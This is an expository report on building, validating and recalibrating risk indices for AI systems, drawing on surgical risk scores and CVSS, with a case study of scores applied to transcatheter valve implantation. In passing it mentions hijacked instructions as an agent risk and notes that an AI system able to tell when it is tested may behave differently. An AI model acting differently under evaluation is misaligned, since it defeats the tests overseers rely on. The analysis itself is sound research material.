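# Generic and Bespoke Risk Indices for New AI Systems

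## What a risk index measures, and what makes it generic or bespoke

A risk index is a rule that turns several observations about a case into one score or grade of risk. Surgeons use such indices to estimate a patient's chance of dying after an operation, and security teams use them to decide which software flaws to repair first. Regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now want a similar score to identify which systems need closer supervision. Some existing scores are generic, meaning they were built for a broad or older class of cases, such as ordinary software, and are applied to AI without redesign. A bespoke index is designed for the class of cases it scores, here advanced AI systems. Whether generic indices stay valid for new AI systems, and whether bespoke ones do better, depends first on how people construct an index and what its numbers mean.

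### How an index is made

The makers of an index choose an outcome (the harmful event to predict) and indicators (the observable facts used to predict it), decide how to weight and combine the indicators, and set cut-offs that divide the scores into grades. For example, *EuroSCORE II* (Nashef, Roques and colleagues, 2012) presents a score for predicting death after heart surgery, built from the records of 22,381 patients in 154 hospitals, collected over twelve weeks in 2010.

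The team chose death in the hospital where the operation took place as the outcome, because every hospital knew which patients had left alive, while only about half of the patients' records showed whether they were alive at 30 or 90 days. Patients go on dying of an operation for about three months, often after they have gone home. The team accepted that this measure would count about four deaths per 100 patients and miss roughly 1.5 more within 90 days.

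Practical limits also shaped the list of indicators. Earlier research had linked the blood marker brain natriuretic peptide to surgical outcomes, but only 7.3% of the patients had a reading, so Nashef and colleagues left it out. They also dropped a rupture of the wall between the heart's lower chambers, which surgeons regard as very dangerous, because only two patients in the data had it and neither died. They expected other indicators, such as urgency, to reflect the danger. Still, a rare and grave feature can be left out of an index because the data contain too few examples of it.

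The team set the weights using logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the coefficients that best fit the recorded deaths. The score adds a constant to the coefficients for the risk factors that apply to the patient, and converts the sum *s* into a probability: p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ). With the published coefficients, a man of 60 who has a planned bypass operation and no other risk factor has a predicted risk of death of 0.5%. If the operation is an emergency and he is in a critical state beforehand, the risk rises to 2.9%. If he has also had heart surgery before, it is 8.4%.

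Other combination rules can have flaws that are easy to miss. *Recursive Governance* (2026) examines a simple score for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. The score multiplies an agent's impact by its autonomy, then adds a weight for every tool the agent can use. The weight is 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data and 5 for one that can take irreversible actions, such as wiring money. Forty read-only tools therefore add 20 points, the same as four tools that can wire money. A harmless indexing agent can land in the top tier because it has many tools. The paper proposes capping the tools' contribution and separating their number from how dangerous they are.

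Cut-offs come last and look the most arbitrary. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates a software flaw as medium if it scores between 4.0 and 6.9 out of 10, and as high from 7.0. The boundary between 6.9 and 7.0 doesn't correspond to any change in the flaw itself, but it may affect a company's deadline for repairing it.

### Fitted scores, expert scores and proxies

EuroSCORE II is a score whose weights were fitted to recorded deaths. Anyone with records of new patients can check its predictions against the deaths among them.

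The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard behind those software grades, has a similar form, with eight inputs and an equation, but a very different origin. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how the experts who maintain CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, gave each level a target range of scores, and looked for an equation that would put the flaws into the right ranges. Mell and colleagues tested the equation by asking twelve of those experts to judge 66 common types of flaw. The scores lay on average 0.13 points from the nearest scale that fitted the experts' judgements. This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its makers' opinion, but it does not show whether flaws with higher scores go on to cause more damage. FIRST, the organisation that manages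 CVSS, does not claim that they do, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score as a measure of severity, not risk.

Expert rules are also the natural starting point for new AI scores. For example, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) rates "skills", packages of instructions and code that an AI agent can load. A language model grades each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: the risk of hijacked instructions, the sensitivity of the data, the irreversibility of its actions, how far damage could spread, and how much worse the skill becomes in combination with others. The formula gives the sensitivity and irreversibility grades a weight of 1.5 and the other three a weight of 2, then divides the total by 2.7 so that the score runs from 0 to 10, like a CVSS score. A skill called windows-control, with grades of 3, 2,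 3, 1 and 3, gets 8.0. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which uses the same formula, labels that result "high", while the first paper labels anything from 7.0 up "malicious", a much stronger claim. An 8 on this scale does not necessarily mean the same danger as a CVSS score of 8.

A proxy is simpler still, because it is one measurable quantity used in place of the risk itself. The best-known proxy for AI risk is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses it to help decide which models carry extra duties. Training compute is attractive because a developer can count it before anyone has used the model. But a compute threshold may only determine whom the law covers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act's thresholds reflect a regulatory choice and that models below them can also pose systemic risk. A proxy can also be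 one input among several. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk continuously, starts from a prior belief based partly on hardware, and treats the same computing power as appropriate in some applications and undesirable in others.

### Ranking and probability

An index can be right in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases that later suffer the outcome above those that do not. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of the outcome. A small invented example separates them. Suppose that someone knew the true chance of harm in ten cases, and that an index doubled every one of them:

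| Case | True chance of harm | Index's prediction | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | no |
| B | 2% | 4% | no |
| C | 3% | 6% | no |
| D | 5% | 10% | no |
| E | 7% | 14% | no |
| F | 9% | 18% | no |
| G | 12% | 24% | no |
| H | 15% | 30% | no |
| I | 20% | 40% | no |
| J | 26% | 52% | yes |

The index ranks the cases perfectly, because the one case that ended in harm scored higher than the nine that did not. Statisticians measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random scoring would average 0.5, and this index gets 1.0. But its probabilities are unreliable, because they add up to two expected harms when the true figures add up to one.

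Whether that matters depends on the decision. An inspector with time for two cases should look at I and J, and the index picks those two. It also works for most other triage decisions, such as which system to test first or where to send a fixed number of staff. But if a rule restricts every case with a 20% chance of harm or more, applying it to the true figures would restrict only I and J, while applying it to the index would also restrict G and H. Any decision that compares a risk with something outside the list, such as a tolerable level of harm, an expected benefit or the price of a safeguard, requires a probability.

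This error has occurred on a large scale in medicine. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart-disease scores on 2 million British patients. The scores ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for the well-calibrated score and 0.776 for the other. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second selected 206. The original EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, was also poorly calibrated by the time it was replaced. Its logistic version still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.79, but it predicted that 7.57% would die when 3.9% did, because surgery had improved since the 1990s. Nashef and colleagues therefore warn against applying a threshold directly to the score. If a hospital loses half as many patients as predicted, for example, a rule meant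 for patients at 20% risk should start at a score of 40%.

Calibration is also the harder of the two to check. If an index predicts two harms in ten cases and only one occurs, the difference could easily be luck. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Nobody has that many recorded cases of the gravest AI harms. An expert score such as CVSS is also not a probability, so no one can test its calibration until someone has worked out how often flaws with a given score, such as 8 out of 10, lead to harm. *SkillVetBench* sensibly recommends its score mainly for ranking and triage.

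### What counts as the case

In surgery the case is one patient having one operation, but in AI it could be several things. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Tools and safeguards usually belong to the system, and users are outside it. Laws and standards often blur these boundaries, and courts have had to decide where they lie. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the system's developers and not with the underlying model, because components of the system had led the model to produce the material.

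An index that scores the model can therefore understate the risk of a product that is significantly more capable than the model inside it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a third-party coding assistant. The index can also overstate the risk of a product in which strong safeguards block most harmful uses. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues that risk is not intrinsic even to the system, but arises when someone deploys the system for a particular question. The risk then depends on how much weight the output carries against other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

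Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, use a scheme from the study of natural disasters to divide risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (who or what could be harmed) and vulnerability (how badly it would affect them). A recommender system on a social network is a mild hazard, but almost every user is exposed to it. A social robot in a care home reaches few people, but they are vulnerable. Exposure and vulnerability are not properties of the model, so examining the model alone won't reveal them.

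Nobody can check an index's calibration unless the index also defines what counts as a case, because a frequency needs a denominator. "A 5% risk of serious harm" could mean that 5% of models cause such harm, that 5% of the products built on one model do, or that there is a 5% chance per year that anything built on the model does.

### From generic to bespoke

Risk indices range from generic to bespoke, and where an index falls depends on its use. EuroSCORE II is bespoke for heart surgery but generic for any single kind of heart operation. Intermediate options include a generic score with its outputs adjusted to local results (recalibration), a generic score with a supplement for features specific to AI, and a new set of indicators on a familiar scale, like the score for agent skills.

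A generic index lets an organisation compare an AI system with the rest of its software on a single scale that staff already know how to read. A broad index can also draw on far more cases. Nashef and colleagues concede that procedure-specific scores do better for narrowly defined operations, but those scores have problems when surgeons combine procedures, because too few patients have had each combination. They list EuroSCORE's global reach as both a limitation and a reason that surgeons accepted it. A local design also does not guarantee a better ranking. *Designing a cardiac surgery mortality risk model with spanish population* reports a score built from 3,316 local patients and tested on 1,302 later ones, of whom 7.2% died. The local score had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.75 for EuroSCORE II. It predicted that 8.3% would die, while EuroSCORE II predicted 5.6%, so the local score was closer,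 but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

One argument for bespoke indices is that a generic index may lack indicators for important risks in a new system. If hijacked instructions are a main route to harm in AI agents and an index has no indicator for them, two agents that differ only in their vulnerability to hijacking will get the same score. Adding data from older cases or adjusting the scores will not fix this. Even with the same indicators, a score can predict less well in unfamiliar cases. In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, a score for predicting falls had an AUC of 0.825 among the older people it was built for and 0.696 among people with learning disabilities.

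A bespoke index starts with little or no outcome data. Zanotti and colleagues class many current AI systems as experimental technologies, meaning that there is too little operating experience to judge their risks. The designers of the agent-skill score gave hijacking a weight of 2 and irreversibility a weight of 1.5 because they judged hijacking to be a primary driver of risk. They may well be right, but they did not derive the weights from a record of harms. *SkillVetBench* reports that the order of its scores stays stable when the weights change, which shows that the ranking is robust but not that it is correct. Fitting the weights to a handful of incidents would not solve this, because a model fitted to so little data mostly learns noise. Van Calster and colleagues consider it reasonable to develop no model at all when the dataset is small.

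*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists the properties of a good risk metric, including that it should apply across different types of model so that people can compare them. It adds that a summary score should take account of context, giving more weight to whatever matters most in a particular use. Both properties are reasonable, but they conflict. Once the weights change with the use, a 6 for a medical assistant and a 6 for a trading agent no longer represent the same level of risk, unless someone has tied both scores to the frequency of an outcome.

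## Statistical theory: when a score carries over to new cases and how it is recalibrated

A risk index carries over to new cases if its indicators relate to the outcome as they did in the old cases. Statisticians write this relation as p(y | x), the probability of the outcome y in a case with the indicators x. If p(y | x) stays the same, an index that gave correct probabilities still gives them. If the relation changes, one adjustment to all the scores may be enough, or the index may need new weights or new indicators.

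### How a population can change

The mildest change is a different mix of cases. Suppose an index gives AI agents that can spend money a 10% chance of causing a loss and all other agents a 1% chance, and both figures are right. If the share of agents that can spend money rises from 20% to 60%, the average risk rises from 2.8% to 6.4%, but both figures are still right. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which presents a fashion dataset for studying such changes, defines this "covariate shift" as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same.

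A new mix of cases can still weaken the ranking, because similar cases are harder to tell apart. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 scores for cardiovascular disease. The scores' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from testing the scores on patients who were more alike.

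The base rate (the overall frequency of the outcome) can also change while harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm in a case equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of how common its indicators are among harmful cases to how common they are among harmless ones. That ratio stays the same, so the odds in every case change in the same proportion. If the overall odds double, a 10% risk becomes 18% and a 1% risk becomes 2%. The index still ranks the cases correctly, but its probabilities are too low.

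Scores for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, by contrast, increasingly overestimated risk. Researchers built them on patients admitted in 2003 and checked them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the overestimation grew.

According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), whether a new mix of cases affects a score's ranking (discrimination) or its probabilities (calibration) depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the indicators cause the outcome, as in many forecasts of a patient's future, discrimination changes and calibration holds. The reverse is true if the outcome causes the indicators, as when a disease causes symptoms. An AI index that combines permissions, which can cause harm, with suspicious log entries, which are effects of harm,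 could lose some discrimination and some calibration.

A change in the relation between indicators and outcome is more serious. Suppose an agent with permission to spend money and an agent that reads outside web pages used to be equally dangerous, so the index gives both a 5% risk. Developers then add a confirmation step for payments, attackers move to web pages, and the true risks become 2% and 8%. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, the average risk is still 5%, so checking the average would not reveal that the index is now wrong for both.

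Evidence from hospitals suggests that such changes are real but less common than they appear. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a decade of intensive care records from Silesia and found that the link with death changed over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics. That number fell to 12 after adjusting for which units had contributed patients, and to 6 after also adjusting for the recorded mix of patients. In a study of heart failure, *Validation of prediction models* found that the effects of the indicators hardly varied between hospitals or periods, but the baseline risk varied substantially.

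The last possibility is a new cause of harm that no indicator covers. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives the example of genomic alterations that are missing from the data and more common in one group of patients than another. The relation between indicators and outcome then appears to have changed, because p(y | x) differs between the groups, but reweighting the recorded indicators won't fully correct the difference. Hijacked instructions could have this effect on an index built for ordinary software. A similar question arises when doctors apply heart-surgery scores to patients who receive a new valve through a catheter.

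Recalibration converts each old score into a new one, so it can't separate cases that the index has already put together. This limit determines the repair:

| What changes | Effect on the index | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases only | Probabilities stay correct, but the ranking may weaken | None needed |
| Base rate, with harmful and harmless cases looking as before | Probabilities are too high or too low, but the ranking holds | Recalibration |
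| Relation between indicators and outcome | Some indicators have too much weight and others too little | New weights |
| A cause that no indicator covers | Cases with different risks get the same score | New indicators or a new index |

### Whether the score means the same thing

These repairs assume that an indicator measures the same thing in old and new cases. That assumption can fail even for a simple medical fact. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

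Psychologists call the general requirement measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ is the underlying trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Two individuals with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to.

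A simple model of the answer to one test question is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where αᵢ is a constant, ξ is the trait, λᵢ is its loading, and εᵢ is noise. If only the constants differ between groups, a fixed correction for the group may make the scores comparable. If the loadings differ, the questions need different weights. If the new group doesn't have the trait at all, the test can't measure it.

Researchers disagree about whether tests designed for humans meet this requirement when given to language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people on a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both of two opposite statements, such as being an extravert and being an introvert. On a five-point scale, this bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama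 2, while the human average was close to zero. GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. On a second questionnaire, none of the models' answers showed the five separate personality factors that researchers find in human answers.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable result. They gave 18 models two personality tests under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies, such as a person who works in an animal shelter. They checked whether the answers were consistent, whether the two tests agreed, and whether the results were related to other traits as they are in people. Some models passed these checks, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. Prompting models to take on a personality also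 affected how they wrote social media posts.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It compares answers to forward questions ("I worry about things") and reverse questions ("I keep my cool"). A real trait moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while a habit of choosing high numbers moves them in the same direction. The covariance between respondents' average forward and reverse answers therefore equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. For neuroticism, the correlation between these averages was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 models. Across five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people.

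These results conflict less than they seem to. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the biographies, so they mostly showed that some models can play an assigned character consistently. Meyer and colleagues gave the models no character and asked what distinguishes one model from another, which is the relevant question for a risk index. Their result is strong evidence against using these questionnaires to infer differences between models. It may not hold to the same degree for more capable models, since the ten proprietary models in the study had less bias than the open ones, though still more than the average person.

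Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI human tests and develop tests specific to AI. One could object that strict invariance is too high a standard. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that its human counterpart, an index of "emancipative values", also fails the requirement across countries, and the creator of that index rejects the requirement. This objection reasonably defends rough comparisons, but it offers little support for a rule with a fixed cut-off, because a small difference in meaning can change the decision.

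A test made for AI doesn't guarantee invariance either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, were unusually hard or easy for models in another language compared with English. The same was true of 31.8% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training can also distort the comparison. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so, as Sühr and colleagues note, extra training on law can raise a model's average without making it more intelligent in general.

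### The ladder of updating

If the indicators do keep their meaning, statisticians can update an index in steps. The first two steps use one formula:

logit(new p) = a + b × logit(old p)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The intercept a moves all predictions up or down, and the slope b changes how far apart they are. An index already well calibrated in this sense has a = 0 and b = 1.

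To **shift the intercept**, the analyst keeps b at 1 and estimates only a. This multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, which is the correction for the change in base rate described above.

**Adjusting the slope.** If b is below 1, the old predictions were too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a 10% risk becomes 25% and a 90% risk becomes 75%. Predictions are often too extreme when the original model fitted noise in a small dataset. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that these two steps leave discrimination unchanged because they keep the cases in the same order.

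**Refitting the weights** means keeping the indicators but re-estimating their weights. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* says that this may be necessary when the effects of the indicators differ and the errors are inconsistent across the range of predictions.

**Adding indicators** is the only step that can add a new cause of harm to the score, provided that someone has recorded that cause in enough cases.

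*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* shows how the steps differ for a lung-surgery score. The researchers first lowered the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119. Adjusting the slope then multiplied every weight by about 1.34. Refitting changed the weights separately, raising the one for kidney disease from 0.152 to 1.543 and lowering the one for opening the chest from 0.497 to −0.917. Opening the chest therefore lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. Even so, the AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703. Both this small gain and the reversed sign could be due to chance.

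The simpler steps often provide most of the benefit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports the Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions, for an index used in early pregnancy. In later patients, shifting the intercept reduced the score from 0.172 to 0.165, and adjusting the slope reduced it to 0.158. Refitting brought it to 0.157, and a version that included the hormone progesterone reached 0.150. Recalibration alone gave nearly two thirds of the total improvement.

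Each further step requires more data. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, shifting the intercept required estimating one number, adjusting the slope as well required two, and refitting required fifteen. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 papers of advice and describes a procedure that compares the updated versions and selects the most conservative one that significantly improves the fit. The review found no method for removing indicators that are no longer useful, which could matter in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

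### A worked recalibration

Suppose an index predicts an average risk of 20% in a new group, but only 8% of cases end in harm. The ratio of observed to expected harms is 8 / 20 = 0.4. The original EuroSCORE had a similar ratio, about 0.37, in Britain and Ireland by 2011.

If b stays at 1 and every case had a prediction of 20%, the intercept is:

a = logit(0.08) − logit(0.20) = −2.44 − (−1.39) ≈ −1.06

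This multiplies the odds by about 0.35. A case with an old prediction of 40% had odds of 0.67 and now has odds of 0.23, which is a risk of about 19%. A rule meant to restrict cases with a risk of 20% or more should therefore start at an old score of about 42%.

Multiplying 40% by 0.4 would give a different answer, 16%, because the ratio describes the group average. The formula changes the odds instead, which keeps every result between 0 and 100%.

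Real predictions vary, so the analyst has to find the value of a that makes the new predictions average 8%. If half the cases had predictions of 5% and the other half 35%, a would be about −1.16, and an old prediction of 40% would become about 17%.

The number of cases matters much more. If the 8% came from 8 harms in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3.5% to 15%. In the simple version of the example, the old 40% could then correspond to a risk from about 9% to 32%.

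### When the outcome is rare

Recalibration fails if no harm has occurred, because the logit of zero is minus infinity and the formula has no finite intercept. A record with no harm can still give an upper bound on the risk. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three.

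At 95% confidence, 300 clean trials exclude only rates above 1%, and excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a system with 300 clean trials might have a true risk of 0.9% or of one in a billion. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound for n clean trials rises to about 4.6/n.

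Full validation requires far more cases. Even the more lenient rule of thumb that Binuya and colleagues report, 100 harmful cases instead of 200, would require about a million cases if the rate of harm were 1 in 10,000.

The rule of three also depends on how people collect the trials, because a harm that nobody notices counts as a clean trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. Trials of AI systems may also not be independent. If a team runs each of 10 tasks 30 times and the system behaves identically every time, the 300 runs contain only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%, not 1%. The bound also assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in testing, which may not hold if the system can tell when it is being tested.

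### Pooling old and new data

Bayesian updating lets an analyst use a small record without ignoring earlier evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible risks based on older cases, and revises it as new results arrive. The estimates stay close to the prior at first, then gradually come to depend mostly on the new data.

It is hard to decide how much the old cases should count. Suppose older systems caused harm in 10 of 1,000 trials and a new system has caused none in 300. If each old trial counts as much as a new one, the combined estimate is 10 in 1,300, or 0.77%. If each old trial counts as a tenth of a new one, the estimate is 1 in 400, or 0.25%. The new system's 300 trials are too few to show which weight is right.

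Full pooling assumes that old and new systems share the same risk once the index has accounted for their indicators. If that were true, 29,700 clean trials of older systems and 300 of the new one would rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the new system can cause harm in a way that the older ones couldn't, the older trials contain no evidence about that harm, and pooling them would create false confidence about it.

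Past experience can help set the weight. Van Calster and colleagues describe tests of a score for predicting COVID-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Across the groups, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. An analyst moving the score to another hospital could use this range as a prior for the correction. Most AI scores have no comparable history, so the prior would have to come largely from judgement.

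A compromise is to reuse only part of the old index. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes fitting the weights on older, related data and using the new cases only to estimate the intercept and slope. This makes sense when the indicators' relative importance has not changed. Another option is a "forgetting factor", which gives cases less weight as they age. It works best when change is gradual, and may adjust too slowly to a sudden new capability.

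### When developers optimise for the score

An index can also change the population it measures. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecast could still be correct if it allowed for the response. Suppose that a system has a 30% risk without precautions, and that each percentage point of announced risk leads people to take precautions that cut the true risk by half a point. Announcing 30% would lower the true risk to 15%, but announcing 20% would lower it to 20%, so that forecast would be correct.

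In this example the forecast is wrong because people became safer. Medical scores can fail in the same way, because doctors who treat high-risk patients more carefully prevent some of the predicted deaths. A low death rate among these patients therefore doesn't show that the score was wrong about their risk without treatment.

Developers can also lower a score without lowering the risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a score adds points for every tool, removing an agent's power to wire money lowers the danger as well as the score, but combining four tools into one lowers only the score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such responses as a change in the population caused by the predictive model.

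The choice of test can have a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's apparent personality changed with the questions used, and that someone could manufacture a profile by choosing which questions to ask. There are incentives to do this in AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review conducted under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

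However, competition doesn't always make a ranking unreliable. After years of competition on two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers created new test sets for both and found that the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this evidence but add that rankings are stable only when the models have the same training data. Competing AI systems are rarely trained on the same data. A threshold is more fragile than a ranking, because a developer near the cut-off needs only a small change in the score to avoid the rule.

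Recalibrating an index after developers respond to it may help for a while, but they can respond again to the new version. Research on performative prediction therefore looks for models that still predict well once people have responded to them. Testing for this requires data on outcomes after people have adapted. For rare AI harms, those data may be too sparse to show whether a lower score reflects a safer system or one that its developer has optimised for the index.

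## Outcome studies in medicine: surgical risk scores applied to a new procedure

Heart surgery provides an unusually full record of doctors applying an existing risk index to a new kind of case. In many elderly people, the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart, stiffens and narrows. For decades surgeons treated this disease, aortic stenosis, by opening the chest and sewing in a new valve. In transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI), doctors deliver the valve through a catheter, usually from an artery in the groin. They first offered TAVI to people who were too ill for surgery, and identified them using risk scores fitted to deaths after open-heart operations.

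Three of these scores were in common use. The logistic EuroSCORE was based on European operations in 1995, its successor EuroSCORE II mainly on European operations in 2010, and the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) score on American operations between 2002 and 2006. Medical recommendations suggested TAVI for patients with a logistic EuroSCORE above 20%. *EuroScore 2 for identification of patients for transapical aortic valve replacement* (Goetzenich, Deppe and colleagues, 2012) describes a hospital in Aachen where doctors in 2008 and 2009 relied mainly on the logistic EuroSCORE to choose between TAVI and surgery.

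Choosing patients this way only requires the scores to predict the risk of surgery accurately. But hospitals also used them to estimate the risk of TAVI itself, which is much harder to predict with these scores.

### What changed

In open surgery, doctors cut into the chest, stop the heart and pass the blood through a machine. TAVI through the groin avoids all of this. Even in Aachen, where doctors inserted the catheter through the tip of the heart, the procedure took 80 minutes on average, compared with 168 for open surgery. Patients spent 1.5 hours on a ventilator instead of 17.

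Silva, Caramori and colleagues (2015) point out in *Performance of Surgical Risk Scores to Predict Mortality* that features that make surgery dangerous may matter little in TAVI. They cite an analysis of PARTNER, a large trial of TAVI. Patients who were inoperable for technical reasons, such as a heavily calcified aorta or a deformed chest wall, did better after TAVI than patients who were inoperable because of their general health. In another analysis of the trial, the STS score independently predicted death after surgery but not after TAVI. This suggests that the relation between the score's indicators and death differed between the two procedures.

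The patients were different too. Their average age was about 81, and many were frail. Doctors assess frailty from signs such as weakness, slow walking and malnutrition, but the common surgical scores do not measure it properly. The logistic EuroSCORE also does not distinguish mild from severe chronic lung disease, although doctors consider the severity when choosing a treatment.

Age alone probably doesn't explain the scores' errors. *Is the EuroSCORE II reliable to estimate operative mortality among octogenarians?* reports 10% more deaths after open surgery than EuroSCORE II predicted, both among 832 patients aged 80 or over and among younger patients. In British TAVI patients, the same score predicted about 50% more deaths than occurred. A more likely explanation for that excess is that TAVI is less dangerous than open surgery.

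TAVI also kept improving. In *Risk modeling in transcatheter aortic valve replacement remains unsolved*, Wolff, Shamekhi and colleagues (2020) followed patients at two German hospitals. Six of 61 patients (10%) died within 30 days in 2008 and 2009, compared with 8 of 538 (1.5%) in 2018. The average logistic EuroSCORE fell only from about 29% to 21%. Doctors had become more experienced and newer valves had replaced the old ones, but the score has no indicator for either. Martin, Sperrin and colleagues (2017), who studied the British patients in *Inadequacy of existing clinical prediction models for predicting mortality*, argue against adding experience to a score used to compare hospitals, because the adjustment could hide the differences that the comparison is meant to find.

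### How the surgical scores performed

Medical studies usually use the c-statistic to report how well a score ranks patients. For an outcome such as death within 30 days, it is the same as the AUC. Silva and colleagues' registry contained 38 deaths and 380 survivors, giving 14,440 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The logistic EuroSCORE had a c-statistic of 0.58, so it ranked about 8,400 pairs correctly, compared with about 7,200 expected from guessing.

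The Brazilian registry covered 418 patients at 18 centres between 2008 and 2013. An independent committee reviewed the complications and deaths. The German study covered 2,946 patients from 2008 to 2018, and the British one 6,676 patients from 2007 to 2014. The table gives each score's average predicted mortality and its c-statistic:

| Score | Brazil (9.1% died) | Germany (3.7% died) | UK (5.4% died) |
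|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic EuroSCORE | 20.2%; 0.58 | 23.4%; 0.63 | 21.9%; 0.57 |
| EuroSCORE II | 6.5%; 0.54 | 7.5%; 0.65 | 8.1%; 0.59 |
| STS | 14.7%; 0.48 | 6.2%; 0.67 | 5.1%; 0.60 |

Two other surgical scores in the Brazilian study did no better. The Ambler score predicted a mortality of 7.0% and had a c-statistic of 0.57, while the Guaragna score predicted 17.3% and had a c-statistic of 0.52. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 38 deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the logistic EuroSCORE's c-statistic is 0.49 to 0.68, so the Brazilian result is compatible with the German one.

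The STS score's average prediction was almost exactly right in Britain, but this is weak evidence that the score works. The British registry didn't record some of the indicators, and the researchers assumed that patients lacked those risk factors, which may have lowered the predictions. The score also exaggerated the differences between patients. Its calibration slope, the b in the recalibration formula, was 0.56, so real differences in log-odds were only about half as large as predicted.

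The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common test of calibration, missed large errors. It divides patients into groups by predicted risk and compares the expected and observed deaths in each group. All five scores passed it in Brazil, even though the logistic EuroSCORE overestimated deaths in every quarter of the patients. Silva and colleagues suggest that the test is too weak for small samples. In Germany, the researchers first fitted a new regression to each score, which corrects the average prediction before the test is applied. The STS score then failed the test, but the logistic EuroSCORE did not, although it had predicted six times too many deaths.

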